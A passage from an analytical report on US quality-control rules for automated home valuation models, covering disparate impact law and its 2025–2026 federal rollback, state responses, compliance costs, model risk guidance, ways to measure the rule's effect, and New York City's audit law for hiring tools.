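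The ban also limits how a lender can correct a biased model. Suppose a lender finds that its AVM undervalues homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods by 5%. Adding 5% to every estimate there would make the value depend on race. The lender can use census data on race to measure the error, because measuring it doesn't change any valuation. But the correction has to be based on something other than race, such as better records of the homes' condition.

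### Disparate impact and the search for an alternative

Disparate impact is a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, adopted a test for such claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes it as "burden-shifting", because the two sides take turns to prove their case:

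1. The challenger shows that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it required them to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. Someone challenging an AVM would have to show that a bank refused home equity loans in Black neighbourhoods because the model had undervalued the homes, not just that the bank made few loans there. The bank would reply that it needs quick and accurate valuations, and a court would very probably accept that as a legitimate interest. The case would then depend on whether a better model or procedure existed.

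Suppose a vendor tests three versions of its AVM (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Within 10% of the price, all homes | More than 10% too low, majority-white areas | More than 10% too low, majority-Black areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 6% | 12% |
| Without the district input | 68% | 13% | 14% |
| With data on the home's condition | 81% | 6% | 8% |

Dropping the district nearly closes the gap, but mostly by making the model worse for everyone else, so it doesn't serve the bank's interest. Adding data on condition cuts the gap from six points to two and slightly improves accuracy, which makes that version a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. The bank might object to the price. If the extra data cost $5 per estimate, a bank making 4,000 loans a year would pay $20,000 more, and a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable.

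A bank that can't alter its vendor's model can still choose how to use it, for example by ordering an appraisal whenever a low estimate would lead to a refusal, whatever the neighbourhood. This would help many borrowers whose homes the AVM had undervalued. It would also leave some inflated valuations uncorrected, because the bank wouldn't check high estimates in the same way.

Disparate impact law deals better with a model's errors than with unfair prices. An AVM that accurately estimates prices held down by discrimination hurts homeowners, but a lender can justify using it because the lender needs to know what the home would sell for.

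### The arguments over adding the requirement

Supporters of the fifth requirement told the agencies that developers often train AVMs on data that reflects past prejudice. The agencies added that the harm could be widespread because a single model values so many homes. A prejudiced appraiser might affect a few hundred valuations a year, while a flaw in a popular AVM could affect many thousands before anyone noticed. One commenter wanted regulators to treat discrimination as a risk to the lender's soundness, and the agencies agreed that it creates legal and operational risks.

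Two opponents of the requirement wrote that documented cases of bias in AVMs were not prevalent. One of them warned that regulating a speculative problem could discourage lenders from using a technology that removes an appraiser's personal prejudice. That is a good argument about disparate treatment, since AVMs generally don't receive the borrower's race, but it doesn't answer the concern about disparate impact. A model that doesn't use race can still make larger errors in Black neighbourhoods, as the Urban Institute's studies found. The agencies accepted that AVMs could reduce human bias but thought they could also introduce discrimination if lenders paid too little attention to that risk.

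The objection about cost was stronger because there was no agreed test. Even a supporter of the flexible approach acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to evaluate AVMs for fair lending. Another commenter complained that the agencies had given lenders no clear performance indicator for spotting bias in a data set. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), which represents estate agents, asked for guidance on which practices might violate the Fair Housing Act. NAR's *Final rule on quality control standards for automated valuation models* notes that the regulators referred to existing guidance and issued no new guidance. One document they cited, a policy statement on discrimination in lending, dates from 1994.

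A few commenters wanted the agencies to set standards for bias testing. Another request was for the release of loan-level records from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset, which holds standardised appraisal data. The release would have been useful whatever test the agencies preferred, because small lenders and outside researchers could have compared models on the same homes.

### The least and the most a lender could do

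A lender that wants to do the minimum could, in a few days, write a policy forbidding discriminatory use of AVMs, get the vendor to confirm that the model contains no protected traits, and apply the same minimum confidence score everywhere. These steps would prevent obvious disparate treatment, but the lender would learn nothing about the model's errors. One commenter argued that compliance takes more than leaving protected traits out of a model and should include tests for bias and disparate impact. The agencies didn't write that into the rule.

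A lender that wants to do as much as possible would compare the following across neighbourhoods with different racial compositions:

- the average signed error
- the share of homes that the model undervalues or overvalues by more than 10%
- the share for which it returns no value
- the share of applications that the lender refuses because of a low estimate

The lender would then look for the cause of any gap, try other models or procedures, and record why it kept or rejected each one. It would repeat this work whenever the vendor changed the model. Few small lenders could do this alone, but a shared tester could produce everything except the count of refusals, which only the lender can provide.

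Both lenders could tell an examiner that their controls suit their size and risk. In 2024, an examiner could have replied to the first lender that controls that ignored unintended effects were inadequate because ECOA and the Fair Housing Act both covered those effects, but that reply is now much weaker.

### How the law changed in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ, whereas the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. The claim about a presumption overstates HUD's test, under which a lender can win by justifying the difference. It is more reasonable to worry that fear of lawsuits may lead a lender to manage its approval rates by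 race.

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

The CFPB followed in April 2026 with a final rule on ECOA, due to take effect after 90 days. Regulators had long accepted statistical evidence of unintentional discrimination under that act. The CFPB now holds that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't allow claims based on effects. Lenders will face claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, a ban it considers a restriction on lenders' free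 speech. It also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to increase lending in particular communities.

Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers objected that discrimination would become much harder to prove, especially as lenders turn to AI. They are right about AVMs, because there is no written record of why a model undervalued the homes on a street, and the developer may not know either.

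For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act still covers most of what the CFPB gave up, but it doesn't protect people from discrimination based on age, marital status or income from public assistance. Suppose an AVM undervalues homes whose owners have lived there for thirty years, because the records show no recent sale. Many of those owners are elderly. They have a claim under the Fair Housing Act only if the error also falls unevenly on a group the Act protects, and under the CFPB's rule they have a claim under ECOA only if somebody intended the result.

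HUD's disparate impact rules have changed direction repeatedly. In 2020 HUD rewrote its 2013 test, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect. HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the regulations and leave the question to the courts. It argued that case law had made them out of date, and it relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then have to decide when disparate impact claims are viable without an agency test. The proposal was still pending when Lehman wrote in late April.

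Deleting the regulations wouldn't end disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because those rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. But fewer federal agencies would bring them. HUD now gives priority to intentional discrimination. The FTC, which enforces the AVM statute against independent mortgage lenders, stopped pursuing disparate impact in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Justice Department still has an appraisal bias case from the Biden administration involving the lender Rocket and a Black homeowner, but both sides were willing to discuss a settlement (Martinez, 2026, *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*).

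The FHFA and the NCUA described their own nondiscrimination rules as unnecessary. In February 2026 the FHFA repealed a 2024 rule that required the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to consider compliance with fair lending law when directing the companies. The repeal took effect on 8 March, according to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule* (2026). FHFA's *Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans* (2026) explains that both companies must still obey the statutes, which HUD and the CFPB administer. A commenter warned that without the rule the FHFA could no longer fine the companies for fair lending violations. The FHFA replied that it could still order a company to stop, but it didn't settle whether it could impose fines.

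In *Nondiscrimination Requirements* (2026), the NCUA proposes to remove a regulation it last amended substantially in 2001. The regulation summarises the Fair Housing Act's rules on loans, appraisals and advertising, and the NCUA fears that an outdated summary will confuse credit unions. The agency adds that the act is mainly HUD's responsibility.

Each explanation is plausible by itself, since a duplicate rule adds paperwork and an outdated one can mislead. But the NCUA was relying on HUD, and the FHFA was relying on both HUD and the CFPB. By then, HUD had proposed leaving disparate impact to the courts, and the CFPB was abandoning it.

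### The lawsuits

In October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts to restore disparate impact and the other protections that the CFPB removed or narrowed. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a group representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) argues that such discrimination persists, citing 2023 New York data in which applicants of colour were denied mortgages more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

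HUD's reasoning about *Loper Bright* may help the plaintiffs. If judges owe no deference to HUD's reading of the Fair Housing Act, they also owe none to the CFPB's reading of ECOA. But winning might not help borrowers who lost out in the meantime, because ECOA protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

### States move the other way

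Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey had already gone further in December 2025, when it adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers home lending. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders.

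The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association mainly argues that New Jersey discarded limits the Supreme Court set on disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities*. The association says the safest way for lenders to avoid liability would therefore be to consider race, which federal law forbids. But lenders have other remedies, such as adding data on the condition of homes, which reduces an AVM's errors without considering anyone's race.

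The association's objections about evidence are stronger. It alleges that a challenger could rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and needn't show that a gap is statistically meaningful. If a lender's true refusal rate is 10% for two groups and it receives 100 applications from each, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 percentage points about 29% of the time. The association also objects that the lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas HUD's test requires the challenger to prove that one did. Proving that none existed would be hard for a small lender that can't inspect its vendor's model, but easier for the vendor, which can build and compare several versions.

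In July 2025 the student loan lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts, agreeing to pay $2.5 million, adopt written controls and test its models. The requirements for controls and testing are far more specific than anything in the AVM rule. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. An AVM's district weight similarly makes a home's valuation depend on other homes in the same district. But location is part of what home buyers pay for, while other students' defaults are not part of the applicant's own finances.

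### A duty that depends on other laws

The fifth requirement refers to "applicable nondiscrimination laws" without limiting them to federal ones. On the plain wording, a mortgage company in New Jersey would need AVM controls that reflect the state's disparate impact rule, even though federal law requires less. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, because the agencies discussed only federal statutes. State attorneys general can enforce the AVM statute against mortgage companies, and they have a reason to argue for the broader reading.

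By referring to other laws, the agencies avoided writing a second definition of discrimination that might conflict with the first. But a change in those laws can make a lender's testing programme unnecessary or inadequate, even if the AVM rule and the model stay the same. This makes the approach a poor basis for an AI evaluation that has to run every year. The agencies could have required lenders to measure large errors by neighbourhood and keep the results, and left other laws to determine when a difference is illegal. Lenders would then have kept measuring through each change in the law.

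### What binds the lender in the hardship case

The AVM rule doesn't cover the language model that reads hardship files, but ECOA and the Fair Housing Act both apply to the lender's decisions. Suppose a Black-sounding name makes the model less likely to recommend a loan modification. The borrower is then treated worse because of race, though nobody at the lender intended it. A court would have to decide whether this counts as disparate treatment under ECOA now that the CFPB looks for evidence of intent. The lender's position would be much worse if it had found the problem in a paired test and kept using the model. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to advise against testing, and a legal duty to test would remove that reason.

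In the earlier example, the model often misread irregular pay slips, which affected a larger share of Black borrowers. The CFPB reads ECOA as offering no remedy for an unintended difference like this. A borrower could still claim disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and propose that an employee read those files instead. But the lender holds the files, so the borrower would probably have to sue just to discover the pattern.

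State law may offer borrowers more protection. New Jersey's rule would apply to a lender there if it survives the challenge. Starting in 2027, Colorado's law will give borrowers an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data. The language model processes every file the same way, so a lender working in several states would find it simpler to test the model once against the strictest standard and correct the errors everywhere than to follow a different standard in each state.

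## Whether the rules worked

Congress ordered quality controls for AVMs in 2010, and the agencies adopted the rule in 2024. By December 2026 it had been in force for 14 months, but there is still no good evidence on whether it has improved home valuations. No agency appears to have announced an enforcement action under the rule, or to have published either its examiners' findings or a survey of lenders' controls. The Justice Department's appraisal bias case against Rocket, which Martinez calls a "Biden-era complaint", began before the rule took effect.

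### What success would look like

The most direct sign that the rule worked would be fewer large errors in the estimates lenders rely on, but nobody publishes those errors by lender or by year. Zillow's figures cover the periods before and after the rule took effect, and its median error for unlisted homes stayed at about 7%. The rule doesn't cover the Zestimate, so these figures don't show whether it worked, but they suggest that at least one large model wasn't improving on its own.

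Smaller gaps between neighbourhoods would be another sign that the rules worked. The Urban Institute and Veros both studied sales from before the rule, and the federal data on appraisals also stop too early. Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Fair housing advocacy*, note that the FHFA has reported no annual figures past 2023. In those data, appraisals fell below the sale price more often in minority areas and exceeded it more often in white areas. Both became less common from about 2020 or 2021, which Goldstein and Squires attribute to federal attention to appraisal bias. But the federal task force on appraisal bias didn't exist until June 2021, and the pandemic was disrupting the housing market at the same time. Without a comparison group, the data can't separate the effect of federal attention from that of the pandemic.

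Better data may come eventually. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a July 2026 law, gives the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, 240 days to study whether the government should collect and release appraisal data. The study is due in March 2027, and any new data would come later.

A drop in losses on misvalued loans would take the longest to detect. Suppose lenders in one region use AVMs to approve 10,000 loans, and 50 of those loans end in foreclosure within two years. Suppose also that the AVM had overvalued 5 of those 50 homes by more than 10%. If the rule halved such cases, the region would see two or three instead of five. But even if the rule did nothing, a region that averages five cases would see two or fewer by chance about one time in eight.

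### What the agencies expected it to cost

The agencies did estimate the cost of compliance for small lenders, and the Federal Register gives their figures:

| Agency | Lenders | Hours per lender | Cost per lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Small national banks and savings associations | 180 | $23,040 |
| Federal Reserve | Small state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | 160 to set up | $18,698 |
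| FDIC | Other small state banks | 120 in the first year, then 40 | $11,958, then $3,683 |
| NCUA | Small credit unions | At most 33 a year | About $1,100 |
| CFPB | Small non-bank companies | 194 in the first year | $23,000, then $7,667 |

These figures are forecasts, and some are rough. The FDIC wrote that it lacked information on the hours, so it assumed them. The NCUA's cost estimate is low partly because it used the average pay at small credit unions, $33 an hour, while the OCC used $128 for senior staff. The 13 to 18 hours that AVMetrics attributed to the agencies covered only record-keeping, which consisted of 40 hours of initial paperwork spread over three years, plus 5 hours a year to maintain it.

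In its breakdown, the CFPB allowed 69 hours for verifying compliance, 65 for writing policies and control systems, and 60 for training, with most of the cost going to legal services. It allowed no time for a statistician because it expected vendors to supply any statistical work. One commenter thought lenders would need to test the models themselves, using controls based on statistical analysis, and estimated that this would take 320 to 480 hours.

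Even at the higher estimates, the cost of the controls would be easy to justify if they prevented bad loans. The OCC estimated a total cost of about $21 million for its 909 affected banks. If each prevented loan saved a bank $30,000 (an invented figure), the banks would recover that cost by preventing about 700 loans, fewer than one each. But no agency publishes the figures needed to check whether they have.

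### What examiners reported

The FDIC searched nearly 22,000 of its examination reports from June 2011 to June 2021 and found 44 that flagged a bank's use or management of AVMs. It concluded that the other 99.8% implied satisfactory practices "(or no AVM use)". The possibility of no AVM use greatly weakens this conclusion, because the FDIC's own experts believed that at most about 10% of its banks used AVMs for decisions the rule covers. If so, only about 2,200 of the reports concerned AVM users, and about 2% of those were flagged, not 0.2%. An examiner who doesn't compare a model's estimates with sale prices is also unlikely to find that the model is inaccurate.

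Future counts will be even harder to interpret. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising a bank. If examiners report fewer problems with AVMs under those policies, the banks may have improved, or the examiners may be letting more problems pass.

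No one publishes a reliable count of American lenders that use AVMs. The FDIC has no data on AVM use by small banks, and the NCUA doesn't ask credit unions about it in their quarterly reports. The PwC survey of British lenders, by contrast, gives the share of new loans valued by AVM.

News reports on appraisal waivers since the rule took effect are anecdotal. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) describes two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, that were relying on waivers to avoid delays and higher fees. They expected a shortage of appraisers when a new format for appraisal reports became compulsory on 2 November 2026. If waivers rose that autumn, the new format would be a likelier cause than the AVM rule.

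### The guidance the rule relied on

The agencies had counted on existing guidance to supply much of the detail missing from the rule. Six and a half months after the rule took effect, three of them replaced the part on model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
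| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Validation | Detailed procedures | The same main parts, with far less detail |
| Independence of validators | Separate reporting lines, and rules on pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |

Validation still means checking that the model's design makes sense, comparing its estimates with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. The new guidance drops most of the instructions for doing this, including how to benchmark a model against alternatives and how to analyse overrides, the cases where bank staff replace the model's figure with their own.

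Some of these omissions matter especially for AVMs. Analysing overrides is one of the best ways to detect value shopping. A cascade can be less accurate than you would expect from testing its AVMs separately, but its fixed order for trying models is a deterministic rule, so it probably doesn't count as a model under the new definition. A bank can still analyse overrides and test cascades, but the guidance no longer gives it much reason to.

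Small banks lose the most guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the new version generally doesn't apply to models at banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless they have significant exposure to model risk. When the AVM rule came out, 2,221 of the 2,936 banks the FDIC supervised had no more than $850 million in assets.

There were good reasons to revise the old guidance. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A bank with eight employees can't run a separate validation department. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, and the new version adds the risk of not using models. For example, a bank that avoids AVMs may leave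 borrowers waiting weeks for an appraisal. But small banks still have to comply with the AVM rule, and they now have less help doing so.

Appendix B of the 2010 guidelines still has the most detailed advice on AVMs. In the August letter reported by the ABA Banking Journal, the bankers asked the agencies to revise it. If the agencies cut it as heavily as they cut the 2011 guidance, lenders could lose the advice to specify a sample size, a testing frequency and an acceptable range of results. The agencies could instead exempt low-risk loans from some of the testing and keep that advice for other loans.

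### The executive order of March 2026

The new guidance followed an executive order of 13 March on mortgage credit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* blames outdated appraisal rules and rigid supervision for slowing down lending and raising its cost, and argues that regulation drove community banks out of the mortgage market. As quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, the order tells the agencies to consider:

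- wider use of alternative valuation models, AI valuation tools, and desktop and hybrid appraisals, in which the appraiser doesn't inspect the home in person
- fewer appraisals for "low-risk transactions", such as small loans and refinancings with a low loan-to-value ratio
- simpler qualifications for appraisers and clear deadlines for appraisals

It also asks bank regulators to consider judging lenders by how well their policies work instead of by technical compliance, and to consider letting lenders correct good-faith errors before taking enforcement action. The first change could suit the AVM rule, because a lender can have a complete policy and still use an inaccurate model. But an examiner can judge whether a lender's AVM controls work only if the lender has tested the model.

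Of the two examples of low-risk loans, the refinancing is more convincing than the small loan. If a homeowner refinances $160,000 on a home valued at $400,000, the home would have to be worth 60% less than the estimate before the debt exceeded its value, so an AVM is accurate enough. A small loan can be much riskier relative to its size. On a $90,000 loan for a home valued at $100,000, an overvaluation of little more than 10% leaves the lender without enough collateral, and percentage errors tend to be larger for cheap homes. The lender would lose fewer dollars than on a large loan, but the borrower could still end up owing more than the home is worth.

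Lenders' groups welcomed the order. On 29 May, eight of them urged the FHFA to speed up the valuation changes, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Trade groups urge FHFA to streamline appraisal requirements* (2026). They argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in the best position to lead because they dominate the mortgage market. One of the groups backs letting borrowers, estate agents and loan officers submit authenticated photos of a home through secure portals, according to America's Credit Unions' *Ongoing pursuit of updating appraisal requirements*. Photos could supply the data on a home's condition that AVMs often lack. However, the people submitting them would have an interest in the loan going through, and authentication proves only that a photo is genuine, so they could still leave out a defect such as a damp wall.

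Appraisers were more guarded. The Appraisal Institute (2026) appreciated the aim of widening access to credit but insisted that reliable valuation remain a "cornerstone" of mortgage lending. A month later its president, Mignogna, wrote that the order gave few specifics but had started a regulatory review that could reshape how lenders evaluate collateral. In August, bankers' groups were still sending the agencies recommendations on how to carry out the order.

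### What regulators have done about AI since

The April 2026 guidance left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the agencies considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems, "in the near future". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to settle many of the questions themselves until regulators issue something firmer.

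By June, without waiting for a new policy, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that its examiners may use (described in Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

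On 4 November the OCC released a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework covers AI in lending, payments, customer service and other ordinary business, with components on testing, monitoring, vendors and human oversight. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of a failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

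By that standard, the language model in the hardship case deserves close attention, because a family could lose its home over a wrong recommendation. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can ask how the lender tested the model, but the framework doesn't require the lender to have tested it.

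### Why the rule's effect is hard to isolate

A simple comparison of valuations before and after October 2025 would not isolate the rule's effect, because mortgage rates moved, vendors updated their models, and regulators rewrote the model risk guidance and much of fair lending law. Many lenders probably also prepared early, since the agencies proposed the rule in June 2023.

Banks that already followed the 2010 guidelines also had little to change. The Federal Reserve expected most of the small banks it supervises either to use no AVMs for these decisions or to comply with minor adjustments. A study of banks alone might therefore find no effect, even if the rule had greatly improved practices at companies that previously had no controls.

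The data needed to judge whether the rule worked exist, but most are private. Lenders have the estimates they used, vendors have records of their models' output, and sale prices are public in most states. The rule doesn't require anyone to combine these records or publish the results.

### A study that could measure it

Bank and credit union regulators issued the 2010 guidelines without the CFPB or the FHFA, so independent mortgage lenders had no equivalent advice from their own regulator. Those lenders should have changed the most when the rule arrived, so researchers can measure the rule's effect by comparing them with banks.

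A researcher would start with the AVM estimates that both groups used for loans before June 2023 and after October 2025. When one of the homes sold, the researcher would use a local price index to adjust the sale price back to the date of the estimate, then count the estimates that were more than 10% too high. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
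|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lenders | 14% | 10% | −4 points |
| Banks | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

The one-point fall at banks stands for whatever improved everywhere, such as better models. Subtracting it leaves the estimated effect of the rule:

−4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The researcher would need about 3,200 sales in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. If a tenth of the homes sell within two years, getting that many sales would require about 32,000 loans per cell, and more because loans from the same lender tend to resemble each other.

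The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The researcher can check this by comparing the groups over several earlier years. If errors at independent lenders were already falling faster in 2019, the three-point difference is weak evidence that the rule reduced errors.

Shared vendors cause a different problem. Suppose independent lenders press a vendor to fix its model, and the vendor sells the improved version to banks as well. Both groups improve, so subtracting the banks' improvement removes part of the rule's real effect. To separate changes in the models from changes in how lenders chose and used them, the researcher could run one frozen version of each model on all the homes. Any remaining difference would come from the lenders' decisions, such as the minimum confidence score they set.

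The April 2026 guidance complicates the comparison too, because it changed the advice for banks but not for independent lenders. If banks relaxed their controls afterwards and their errors grew, the rule would look more effective than it was. The best period for comparing loans made under the rule therefore runs only from 1 October 2025 to 17 April 2026. Credit unions could provide another check. The NCUA had signed the 2010 guidelines, but its written advice on AVMs was less detailed than the bank regulators', so the rule's effect on credit unions should fall between its effects on banks and on independent lenders. But so few credit unions use AVMs that the sample might be too small.

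Measuring gaps between neighbourhoods would take the same data, split by census tract, and many more sales. Measuring losses would take several more years. Researchers would depend on regulators to obtain the estimates for all of this, because a lender with poor results has no reason to volunteer them.

A cheaper study could use public data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many lenders report the property value they relied on for each mortgage application and their reasons for any refusal, which can include inadequate collateral. A researcher could compare how often the two groups gave that reason before and after the rule. But the records don't show whether the value came from an AVM, and a drop in such refusals could mean either fewer undervaluations or more inflated estimates. The March executive order also asks the CFPB to consider exempting more small banks from this reporting,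 which would shrink the comparison group.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Outsiders could at least try to measure compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates in the city before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

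The city also prescribes the main calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool shortlists 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is:

42 ÷ 50 = 0.84

Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

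For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Many of the 95% of employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, in which case they didn't break it. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's regulations, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than an interview and then post nothing, and nobody outside the company can check that decision.

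The absence of an audit report doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and co-authors call "null compliance." If only 18 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, compliance with the posting rule would be 100%. If 180 used one, it would be 10%, and the students would have seen the same websites.

The same discretion makes the high impact ratios hard to interpret. An employer that gets a bad audit result can stop using the tool, as the law's supporters would want. It can also change how recruiters use the score, decide that the law no longer applies, and keep the audit private. The effect on the published results is similar to what happens when an AVM vendor withholds its doubtful estimates.

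The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, did little to settle the uncertainty. It relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Candidates seldom know that a tool has screened them, so few have reason to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of them didn't reach the right department.

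The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These were not proven, but the difference is far too large for a few borderline cases to explain. It is also a reason to doubt the FDIC's count of 44 flags, since a regulator that finds few problems may not have looked closely.

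### What a public record would need to contain

New York's posting requirement let students check compliance in a few weeks by searching websites. Outsiders cannot check compliance with the AVM rule this way. Lenders keep their AVM policies and test results in their own files, so a website search would not reveal even complete noncompliance, and regulators may or may not ask to see the files.

But a posting requirement works poorly when each company decides privately whether the law covers it. AVM lenders have some of the same discretion, because a bank can classify an estimate as portfolio monitoring or as a check on an appraisal, and the rule covers neither use. Regulators could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every company to respond, including those that consider themselves exempt. In New York, each large employer could file a short statement that names any screening tool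 it uses and either links to the audit or explains why the law doesn't apply. Failing to file would then be a violation that anyone could see.

Regulators could add one field to the data that lenders already report for each mortgage application, recording whether the value came from an appraisal, an AVM, a waiver or some other method, and the name of any AVM. Lenders would fill it in for every loan, including those they thought the rule didn't cover. Researchers could then match the loans to later sales and compare models without relying on the vendors' own figures. The agencies would have to release exact property values and addresses only to approved researchers, because the full records could identify borrowers.
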